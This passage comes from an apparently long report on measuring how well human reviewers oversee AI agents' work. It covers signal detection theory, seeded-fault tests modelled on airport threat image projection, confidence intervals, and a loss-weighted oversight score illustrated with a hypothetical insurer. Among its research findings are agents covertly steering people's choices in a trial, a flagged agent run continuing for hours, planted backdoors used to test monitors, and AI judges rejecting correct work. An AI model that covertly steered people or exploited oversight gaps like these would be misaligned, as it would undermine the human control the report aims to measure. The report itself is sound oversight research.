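The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* compares several signs of review quality with actual catches. Participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects in agents' code. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Review time therefore looks useful, although some of the extra minutes probably went on fixing the defect. But faster review isn't always worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

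In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible activity was a poor guide to whether people caught the defect. On tasks where they caught it, they typed nothing for 62% of the time, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably separate catches from misses. Confidence didn't help much either, since people rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses.

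Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. A manager could therefore learn something by asking a reviewer which of the day's checks were unusually hurried, but not by comparing two reviewers' ratings.

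### Sensitivity and response bias

To measure a catch rate, a company needs items it knows are faulty. It also needs items it knows are sound, because a reviewer can catch every fault by refusing everything. Overall accuracy doesn't solve this problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that both accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

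Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart, from response bias, their readiness to report one of them. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the theory to study people who oversee AI. They discuss how the task, the system and the person can affect sensitivity and response bias.

The theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer stops an item when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sound items and faulty items each produce a bell curve of suspicion, and the two curves overlap. In the basic version, both curves have the same spread, and sensitivity is the distance between their means in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. *Measuring the Human Contribution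 When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work. With *c* for the catch rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate, they are

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*a*)

response bias: *b* = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*a*)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A *d*′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell faulty items from sound ones. A positive *b* means the reviewer is reluctant to stop items, and a negative *b* means they stop them readily.

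Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 claims, of which 20 are faulty:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims stopped, out of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Sound claims stopped, out of 980 | 49 | 392 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.49 | 1.09 |
| Response bias (*b*) | 0.40 | −0.29 |

The second reviewer catches as many faults as the first only by stopping eight times as many sound claims. If the second reviewer raised false alarms as rarely as the first, they would catch only 29% of the faults. This reviewer needs training or better material. A reviewer with high sensitivity who rarely stops claims may instead need a different bonus scheme or a manager who doesn't complain about delays.

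*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company measuring only catch rates could give a nearly perfect score to a reviewer that rejects almost all correct work, although the reviewers in the study were five AI models. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and the researchers varied how much checking was described in the account accompanying each one. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

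The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. A reviewer should stop an item when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

*β* = (sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The cost of each error is how much more it costs than the right decision. If a false alarm at the insurer costs A$12 for a full check and a miss costs A$5,000, *β* is 49 × 12/5,000, or about 0.12. The reviewer should then stop a claim even when the evidence is eight times as likely to appear in a sound claim as in a faulty one. For the first reviewer in the table, the best threshold would catch about 98% of the faults but stop 344 sound claims a day instead of 49. The extra checks would cost about A$3,500 a day and prevent about A$18,000 in losses. But full checks of the sound claims alone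 would take 69 hours a day, so the reviewer can't adopt that threshold unless the company hires people to do the checks.

### How to run a seeded-fault test

A seeded fault is a known fault that a company places in a reviewer's queue to measure the reviewer's catch rate. The company makes sure the fault can't take effect. The dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved were seeded faults in a single experiment. Airports use seeded faults continuously. In threat image projection (TIP), an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer (the screener) reports it.

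*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for the people who review agents' work at AI developers. It notes that US rules already require TIP-style tests of airport screeners, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

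The insurer should first choose which faults to seed. Reid and colleagues suggest invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. At the insurer, these could include a storm in the wrong suburb, an expired policy and a wrong total, in roughly the proportions in which such faults reach the reviewer. Since the agents remove many obvious faults, the insurer should run each candidate past its internal checkers and seed only those that get through. It should also establish which faults a competent person could find in the material supplied, so that it doesn't blame the reviewer for missing the rest.

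Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the whole system, but provides little information about the reviewers if the monitors are good. If the monitors stop 95 of 100 planted flaws, the reviewers are tested on only five.

A seeded fault can also be a flawed proposal. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving senior staff such proposals from agents, for decisions that the company reserves for people, and counting how many they override. They cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

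The seeds must look like ordinary work. The insurer could copy an old claim, change only the location of the storm, and have the audit agent write a new summary. If an employee wrote the summary instead, reviewers might identify the seed by its style without comparing the addresses.

The insurer then inserts the seeds at random times and at a known rate. Airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. Ten seeds a day would be about 1% of the insurer's queue and would raise the share of faulty claims from 2% to about 3%. The increase may make the reviewer more alert, because people miss fewer faults when faults are more common. Airports use TIP partly for that benefit. But a catch rate measured during seeding may not last after the seeding stops.

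A separate control must stop every seed from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides. At an airport, the screener has to examine the bag again without the projected threat, in case the bag contains a real one. The insurer could give each seeded claim a policy number that the payment system always rejects, and test this block before adding the first seed. The insurer should also keep seeds out of its customer letters, accounts and the agents' training data.

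As in a test of reviewability, a catch counts only if the reviewer identifies the fault. Chen and colleagues call this a "right-reason hit", and 98% of their models' catches qualified. To measure false alarms, the insurer could add ten claims a day that experts have already judged sound. It should also record whether the reviewer acted in time. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

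Finally, reviewers need to learn how they did. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that displays a message after a catch, after a miss, and after an alarm when it had projected nothing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

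### What TIP has shown at airports

The best evidence that such scores are meaningful comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

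Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners scored higher on TIP than on covert tests, where they averaged 79%, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and no correlation in another.

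Buser and colleagues also calculated how many seeds it takes to compare individuals. Reliability, in their sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

About 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. Using 200 raises reliability to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400. At ten seeds a day, one reviewer at the insurer would need about eight five-day weeks to see that many, assuming that the formula and the airport's figures also apply to claims.

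The test became less informative as screeners did better. Over the four years, the number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per half-year, because most scores had moved close to the maximum. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

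TIP at this airport also produced no usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to a projected threat, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system recorded only total rejections. Complete bag images prepared in advance, some with threats and some without, would solve this. Finished claims are easier to prepare than X-ray images, so the insurer could avoid the problem from the start.

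Continuous seeding can show when people miss things as well as how often. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The insurer could compare catch rates in the first and sixth hours of a shift, or on quiet and busy days, and set the length of its shifts accordingly.

### Faults nobody thought to seed

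A reviewer could catch every seeded fault and still miss kinds of fault that the company has never imagined. Blind second review can find some of these. A second reviewer examines a random sample of items with plenty of time and without knowing what the first decided. If the sample includes both refused and approved items, the second reviewer can also find false alarms. Reid and colleagues recommend treating unhurried assessments like these as the standard and comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

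Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 600 claims. The first finds eight faults, the second finds nine, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's nine faults, or 67%. If they miss faults independently, the first reviewer's eight faults are about 67% of the total, so the claims contain about 12 faults, of which the two reviewers have found 11. If both tend to overlook the same kind of fault, the total is higher and the first reviewer caught less than 67% of it.

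A second review takes much more time than seeding. At 12 minutes per claim, it would take 120 hours and yield only nine faults on which to test the first reviewer, whereas the insurer would see nine seeds in a day. It makes sense to use seeds for routine measurement and second reviews for occasional samples, particularly after a change of model.

Some faults are found only after an item takes effect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and how severe they were. They would also record whether each defect was found during review, between review and use, or after use. An insurer keeping such records could include complaints, corrections and later fraud investigations.

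Customers who receive too little are more likely to complain than those who receive too much, so complaints alone would make the reviewer look worse at catching underpayments than overpayments. The insurer should therefore follow a random sample of claims for several months, whether or not anyone complains. Any new kind of fault it finds can become a seed.

### How many seeds are enough

A catch rate from a small test is a rough estimate. For a large test, the 95% confidence interval around a measured catch rate *p* is approximately

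*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of seeds. For Anthropic's 1,053 commands, this gives the two-point margin around the testers' 13.6%. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeds, the measured rate is 60%, but an exact calculation gives an interval from about 36% to 81%. A company couldn't tell from this whether the reviewer misses most faults or catches four out of five.

A perfect score can also mislead. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Thirty catches and no misses therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10%. For any test with no misses, dividing three by the number of seeded faults gives this upper limit approximately.

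Comparing two results takes still more seeds. Suppose the insurer redesigns its summaries and the reviewer's score rises from 12 to 16 out of 20. That is an improvement of 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 28, so it could easily be luck. The insurer would need about 80 seeds before the change and 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

These calculations assume that the seeds are independent. If 100 seeds are copies of five old claims with different names, a reviewer who misses one copy will probably miss the others, so the test provides much less evidence than 100 independent seeds would. The insurer should therefore use many source claims. The mix of faults also matters, as it does for reviewability. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of defects that people caught ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

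The method works best where people review a lot of similar items. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review only about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week. One seed a week would be 2% of that queue, and it would take about two years to reach 100 seeds. Such a team could run separate test sessions with many more seeds, but reviewers would know they were in a test.

### Objections to testing reviewers

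Seeding uses attention that reviewers may not have. Mitchell and colleagues describe people who already struggle to keep up with the volume of agents' output. If the ten seeds each get the same 21.6 seconds as every other claim, they take less than four minutes of a six-hour day. If each gets a full 12-minute check, they take two hours, enough to check ten real claims. A company can limit the burden by telling reviewers that a claim was a seed as soon as they stop it, and by removing real work from the queue to make room. It can also pause seeding once its estimate is precise enough.

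Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. In one study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A screener who learns that the system has projected nothing may even wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A company can check for this recognition by comparing how often reviewers catch new and old seeds, and by occasionally running a covert test that doesn't use the seeding software. At the insurer, an employee could file an invalid claim through the public website, with the finance department ready to block the payment.

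Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so scores probably exceed real performance. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of good review, but a low score is still worrying. Continuous seeding reduces the difference between tested and ordinary work, because reviewers know that any item might be a seed. The insurer can tell them this without invalidating the test, as long as it doesn't reveal which claims it has seeded.

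Disagreement about what counts as a fault is harder to resolve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked. For fairness, Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard before anyone can score a reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring example in which a system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair under a standard that requires 80%, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The AI's developer and the employer may use different standards, and it isn't clear whether the employer's reviewer must follow the developer's.

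A company can have several experts judge each proposed seed separately and use only the seeds that all of them would refuse. That makes the scoring fair but the test easier than the job, because the disputed cases are often the ones that most need human judgment. The company could also give reviewers some disputed cases and report how often they agree with one another, without counting either answer as a miss.

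Individual scores can also become a form of workplace surveillance. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. In the last half-year of their data, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 projected threats per screener, more than any of them had seen. Disciplining a reviewer for catching 12 of 20 seeded faults would be far less justified.

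The insurer could show each reviewer's scores only to that reviewer and give managers the team's results by type of fault, time of day and workload. It could then test its own decisions, for example by comparing catch rates at 1,000 claims a day and at 200. If the same people catch a far larger share of faults at 200, disciplining them for their scores at 1,000 would punish them for the workload their manager set.

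## Weighting each review by consequence and reviewability

A reviewer who catches 60% of seeded faults could be missing typing errors or million-dollar mistakes. A catch rate gives every fault the same weight, just as an approval count does with approvals. Telling the two hypothetical insurers apart requires estimating how likely each action is to be faulty, how much harm the fault would do, and how likely the reviewer is to stop it.

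### How to grade consequence

The consequence of an action is the loss expected if a faulty version of it takes effect. It depends on the size of the loss, the number of people affected, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long the fault goes unnoticed.

The loss is often smaller than the sum involved. If the insurer pays A$520 on a claim worth A$250, it loses A$270. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore measures harm against a stated baseline of what would have happened otherwise. The insurer should measure its customers' losses in the same way. If it pays A$250 on a claim worth A$520, its own accounts show a saving, but the customer has lost A$270. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating the people affected by an agent as part of the organisation that deployed it, since they may bear the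 consequences without having agreed to anything.

A small error can become large through repetition. Suppose the agents apply a wrong rule that underpays 20 customers a day by A$50 each. The customers lose A$7,000 if someone notices after a week and A$90,000 if it takes 90 days. The consequence of approving that rule should include every claim it will affect before anyone is likely to discover the error. Fast systems leave less time for discovery. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, after new software reactivated old code.

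For reversibility, Srivastava proposes four classes of action, R0 to R3. The examples and the last column below apply them to the insurer.

| Class | Example at the insurer | What a review after the act can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no external effect | An agent drafts a letter | Everything, because nobody has received the letter |
| R1, automatically reversible | An agent queues a payment that software can cancel until midnight | Everything, if the reviewer acts before midnight |
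| R2, reversible with effort or compensation | An agent pays the wrong customer | Recovery of part of the money |
| R3, irreversible | An agent sends a medical file to the wrong address | Nothing for this customer |

An approval sought after an irreversible act is a notification, and it should score zero as control over that act, however carefully the person reads it. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents carry out "notify" actions while an operator is aware of them, but requires a person's explicit consent for "approve" actions. Srivastava similarly rejects a claim of human oversight if the reviewer can neither block nor reverse the action.

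A late review of a partly reversible action deserves partial credit. If the insurer can recover 40% of a mistaken payment by the time the reviewer sees it, a reviewer who spots every such mistake prevents 40% of the loss. Notifications can also help someone correct the agents before they act again, but that protects later customers and doesn't reduce the original loss.

Delay can unintentionally reduce a review to a notification of what has already happened. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident in which AI monitors flag 5,000 actions for a team that normally reviews about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that pace would take nearly two years, and the agents could keep acting in the meantime. The reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but it isn't clear they could work fast enough.

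### Money, tiers and multiplied ranks

Money is the most convenient unit for measuring consequence because amounts can be added and compared. But many harms have no obvious price, and an estimate in dollars can look more exact than it is.

Severity tiers avoid some of this difficulty. According to an NDIA presentation, the top tier of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a financial loss above $10 million. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, sorted government decisions into four levels. Level I decisions often had brief, reversible effects, while those of Level IV decisions were often irreversible and perpetual. A system could make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the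 final decision at Levels III and IV.

Tiers are quick to apply and easy to explain, but they don't show how far apart two cases are. For example, losses of $11 million and $11 billion fall into the same military tier.

An organisation's scoring method can also distort the tiers it assigns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up the answers to 65 risk questions, for a maximum of 169 points. Questions about impact contribute up to 52 points and questions about data up to 55. A system with the maximum for impact and zero elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows that answers about data can count for more than answers about harm.

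Failure mode and effects analysis, an established method in aerospace and car manufacturing, multiplies ranks instead. A team lists the ways a process could fail and ranks each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The product is the risk priority number. The method seems well suited to boundary review because it covers harm, likelihood and the chance of a miss.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why the multiplication is unsound. The ranks are ordinal, so they put failures in order but don't specify the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. With severity listed first, a failure ranked (3, 8, 8) and another ranked (8, 3, 8) both have a risk priority number of 192. If the severity of each rises by one point, the first number rises to 256 and the second only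 to 216, for no reason to do with the failures themselves.

The product can also hide a deadly failure. Quality Digest, a trade publication, compares one failure ranked 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with another ranked 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second causes a minor annoyance. The older manuals therefore required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The American and German car industries have since dropped the number. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* and VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023) both report that "action priority" tables replace it in their joint handbook. These tables give the most weight to severity.

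### A score for human control

Multiplication is sound when the quantities are probabilities and measured losses. Srivastava and Sah use it to express the expected loss from an automated system as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. The same reasoning gives an illustrative score for human review:

*Q* = Σ(*p* × *L* × *r* × *e*) ÷ Σ(*p* × *L*).

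Here *p* is the probability that an action is faulty when it reaches the boundary, *L* is its consequence, *r* is reviewability and *e* is attentiveness. Since *r* × *e* is the catch rate, the numerator is the loss that reviewers can be expected to stop. The denominator is the loss expected with no human review, so *Q* is the share of expected loss that reviewers stop.

Both sums cover all consequential actions, including those that no person sees. An unseen action adds to the denominator but not the numerator. The agents' own checks happen before the boundary, so *p* should count only the faults that remain after those checks, and *r* and *e* should be measured in tests that use faults of that kind.

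*Q* combines standard parts, and others have published similar measures. Pistillo and colleagues propose a seeded-flaw test that weights every flaw equally. Srivastava multiplies together the probabilities that someone detects a failure, intervenes in time and contains it. Under certain assumptions, the product is the fraction by which expected loss falls, so a reviewer who detects every fault but always acts too late prevents no loss. *Q* applies a similar fraction to each kind of action and weights it by what is at stake. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions, and nobody has tested this for *Q* either.

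### Two insurers with 1,000 approvals each

For simplicity, suppose that 1% of the insurer's claims are faulty when they reach the boundary. A faulty routine claim costs the insurer A$100, and a faulty large claim costs it A$100,000. The expected daily loss is then A$990 from the 990 routine claims and A$10,000 from the ten large claims.

Under design A, the reviewer spends 21.6 seconds reading each claim's summary. The summaries show half the faults in routine claims but only a quarter of those in large claims, because large claims depend more on documents the reviewer never opens. At that speed, the reviewer finds one in five of the faults the summaries show. Under design B, the reviewer spends the same six hours on the ten large claims, or 36 minutes each with the full file, and approves the rest without reading them.

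| | Expected loss | Catch rate, design A | Loss stopped, A | Catch rate, design B | Loss stopped, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 routine claims | A$990 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | A$99 | 0% | A$0 |
| 10 large claims | A$10,000 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% | A$500 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% | A$6,000 |
| All claims | A$10,990 | | A$599 | | A$6,000 |

Design A prevents about 5.5% (599/10,990) of the expected loss on claims, and Design B prevents about 55%. Both insurers record 1,000 human approvals and pay for six hours of work.

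These scores leave out the daily internal transfer. If it has a 0.5% chance of being faulty and a fault would lose A$1 million, it adds A$5,000 to the expected loss, half as much as all the large claims together. With no review of the transfer, *Q* falls to about 3.7% for design A and 37.5% for design B. If a colleague in the finance department had to release the transfer and caught 60% of its faults, design B's score would rise to about 56%, because that one approval would prevent half as much expected loss as the reviewer's whole day of work.

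Using severity tiers as numbers would distort the calculation. Suppose the insurer put routine claims in tier 1 and large claims in tier 4, then entered 1 and 4 as the values of *L*. If we ignore the transfer, design A would score about 9.8% and design B about 2.3%. The ranking reverses because an A$100,000 mistake now counts as only four times as bad as an A$100 one.

### When the estimates are wrong

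Nobody knows *p* and *L* exactly, and a company may not have a complete list of what can go wrong. Two hospital teams predicted how the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, and Shebl and colleagues compared their predictions with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses. The teams' estimates of how often failures occurred bore little relation to the reports, though hospital staff don't report every incident. An insurer that left a whole kind of action off its list would get a higher *Q* than it deserved.

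People can also disagree about which actions are dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that the answer depends on the context and on how much risk someone will tolerate. A single disaster doesn't settle how dangerous an action is. Srivastava and Sah infer from Knight Capital's loss that the firm had a 98% chance of failure each time it installed new software, but one bad installation can't establish that rate, especially without knowing how many earlier ones went well.

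Design B still scores higher than design A under much of this uncertainty. With everything else unchanged, design A would score higher only if the average loss on a faulty large claim were below A$1,800, instead of A$100,000. The scores themselves are less stable. Design B scores 50% if the chance of a faulty transfer is 0.1%, but 19% if it is 2%. The insurer could use *Q* to choose between the designs with some confidence, but should be cautious about telling a regulator that people stop 37.5% of its expected losses.

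An assumed catch rate can be as important as an assumed loss. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether AI agents are reliable enough for business use, assumes a success rate for human review. When that rate was set lower, the share of cases that needed review rose or stayed the same for every system, even though the evidence about the agents' performance was the same.

Missing information shouldn't count in a system's favour. The Canadian assessment tool tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, which can lower the impact level. Srivastava, by contrast, treats a claim without adequate evidence as unresolved, not safe. Until an insurer has tested its reviewer on a class of action, it should enter a catch rate of zero. It should also calculate *Q* across the plausible range of *p* and *L* and publish the lowest result beside its best estimate.

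Even an exact *Q* would describe only the share of loss that people stop. If better agents made every fault ten times rarer, the expected loss would fall by 90% and *Q* would stay the same. A company therefore also needs to report the remaining loss in dollars.

### Harms that an average hides

Suppose the collective has a one-in-a-million chance each day of making an error that would cost A$100 million and bankrupt the insurer. The expected loss is only A$100 a day. Adding the action that carries this risk, with no human review, would lower design B's score from 37.5% to 37.3%. An owner might or might not accept the risk, but nobody could notice it from such a small change in *Q*.

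Srivastava handles such cases by separating expected loss from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The insurer wouldn't need to estimate the scenario's probability. It would describe the scenario, such as one wrong storm record that affects every claim in a city, and ask whether it could survive the loss. Expected losses can be added even when many claims fail together, but the total doesn't show that they would all fail on the same day.

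Some harms should be left out of the sum. There is no agreed way to measure how badly a decision has violated someone's fundamental rights, let alone to price it. If the insurer valued a leaked medical file at A$500, one well-reviewed large claim could outweigh 200 leaks. Srivastava records privacy, discrimination, dignity and other kinds of harm separately and doesn't convert them to money. Some actions are prohibited, whatever their expected cost. The insurer could still calculate a separate *Q* for privacy by counting people instead of dollars. If unreviewed messages would expose 40 customers a year and reviewers protect 10 of them, the score is 25%.

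A total in dollars also doesn't show who loses them. Design B lets through about ten faulty routine claims a day, and design A about nine. The difference is worth only A$99, but suppose the agents often misplace addresses in caravan parks, so that the same few hundred residents bear most of the errors. A$100 may be a week's food for one of them. These residents would have some protection under design A and none under design B, even though B's overall score is ten times A's. Calculating *Q* for each group of customers would show this, if the insurer knows which customers belong to which group.

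### False alarms and relabelled actions

*Q* doesn't include the burden of review. Like a catch rate, it leaves out false alarms, which keep honest customers waiting for their money, so the false-alarm rate has to appear beside it.

The reviewer's time has a cost too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a condition for when review is worthwhile on average. It lowers the expected loss only if the chance that an item is correct is less than

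1 − *h* − *k*/*L*,

where *h* is the chance that the item is still wrong after review and *k* is the cost of reviewing it. At A$60 an hour, design A's 21.6 seconds cost A$0.36. A routine claim is correct 99% of the time and remains wrong after review 0.9% of the time, so the limit is 1 − 0.009 − 0.0036, or 98.7%. Since 99% is above the limit, the quick look costs more than it saves. It prevents an average loss of only ten cents. The 36 minutes that design B gives each large claim cost A$36 and prevent an average loss of A$600.

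A company can also raise *Q* without improving anything. If the second insurer classified its transfer as internal bookkeeping and dropped it from the list, its score would rise from 37.5% to 55%. If it kept the transfer but doubled its estimate of the loss on large claims, which its reviewer handles well, the score would rise to 46%.

Several rules would make this harder. The list of actions should come from the agents' permissions and the payment records instead of the reviewer's queue. Someone who doesn't manage the reviewers should set *p* and *L* before seeing any test results. Srivastava adds that an existing safeguard must not lower an action's consequence class. Otherwise the insurer could call transfers low-risk because a person approves them, then use the low risk to justify a careless approval. These rules still leave room for judgment, and Srivastava lists the gaming of ratings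 as an open problem.

### What to report beside the score

A useful report would show where the score came from and what it leaves out. The table does this for the two designs, both of which leave the transfer unreviewed. The false-alarm rates and test results are invented, like the rest.

| Item | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions a day | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Human approvals recorded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
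| Actions that a person examined | 1,000, for 21.6 seconds each | 10, for 36 minutes each |
| Share of expected loss in the examined actions | 69% | 63% |
| Share of expected loss stopped (*Q*) | 3.7% | 37.5% |
| Range of *Q*, from 100 seeded faults in each reviewed class | 1% to 8% | 31% to 44% |
| Expected loss remaining each day | A$15,391 | A$9,990 |
| False-alarm rate on examined claims | 1% | 10% |
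| Worst class | Transfers, 0% stopped | Transfers and routine claims, 0% stopped |
| Largest single loss that no person reviews | A$1 million | A$1 million |

Coverage needs two rows because the share of actions reviewed can be very different from the share of expected loss reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from company disclosures that less than 0.01% of agent activity inside leading AI developers reaches human safety review. That activity could account for most of the expected loss or almost none of it, depending on how well the AI monitors choose what to send to humans.

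The range in the table reflects only chance variation in the seeded-fault tests, not uncertainty about *p* and *L*. In Srivastava's hypothetical example of an agent that issues refunds, a safeguard blocks all 25 excessive refunds in a test but still counts as unproven, because 25 attempts are too few to confirm the 10% limit set in advance.

The report should also identify who ran the tests. When the consequences are high, Srivastava gives no credit for a team's oversight if the team measured it itself. The report should also describe the reviewer's position, since a test session may not show whether the reviewer can refuse real items without trouble. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

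### How the score would change an autonomy rating

On the five-level scale described earlier, both reviewers are level 4 approvers. It would be better to rate each class of action separately and assign level 4 only if the measured catch rate passed a threshold set in advance. Classes below the threshold would be level 5, because the reviewer is in practice an observer.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a military engineering standard, provides a precedent. It classes software as autonomous if it controls potentially dangerous equipment with no possibility of safe detection and intervention, and as semi-autonomous if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Engineers combine this category with the severity of the hazard to determine how rigorously they must examine the software. The presence of a person is not enough to lower the category. The category depends on whether intervention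 is possible, but the insurer would also have to show that it happens.

Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at 50% and applies it to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Design A fails for every class, so its collective is rated level 5 in all of them, despite 1,000 approvals a day. Design B's reviewer catches 60 of 100 seeded faults in large claims, but the interval starts at 49.7%, so even this class fails. If the reviewer caught 120 of 200, the interval would start at about 53% and large claims would move to level 4. The 50% threshold is a policy choice, and a regulator might set a much higher one for a transfer of A$1 million.

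The overall rating should be the most autonomous level found among the high-consequence classes, not an average of all classes. Design B therefore stays at level 5 until someone reviews the transfer. If the finance colleague's catch rate also passed the threshold, the insurer could report "level 4 for large claims and transfers, level 5 for routine claims, 56% of expected loss stopped by people". Level 5 may be reasonable for routine claims. Reid and colleagues accept that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions.

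A collective with a high autonomy level could still be safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would let organisations relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate their reliability. A company that did so should report both a higher autonomy level and the lower expected loss that justified the change, because people would control less of the outcome.

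The rating should also expire when a change to the system invalidates the evidence behind it. Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to the model, tools, permissions and other components in use during the test, so a change to one component affects only the evidence that depends on that component. In the refund example, a small correction to the agent's instructions leaves all the evidence valid, but a major change of model invalidates the test of excessive refunds. If the insurer replaced the model behind its audit agent, the new summaries might hide different faults, so any class whose review relied on them would return to level 5 until the insurer had retested its reviewers.

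## Where to spend limited human attention

An insurer that learns how little its reviewers catch may not be able to hire the 34 people needed to check every claim fully. It could instead send its one reviewer fewer items, ask for approval earlier, check a random sample, rotate staff, or let software approve in that person's place.

### Sending the reviewer less

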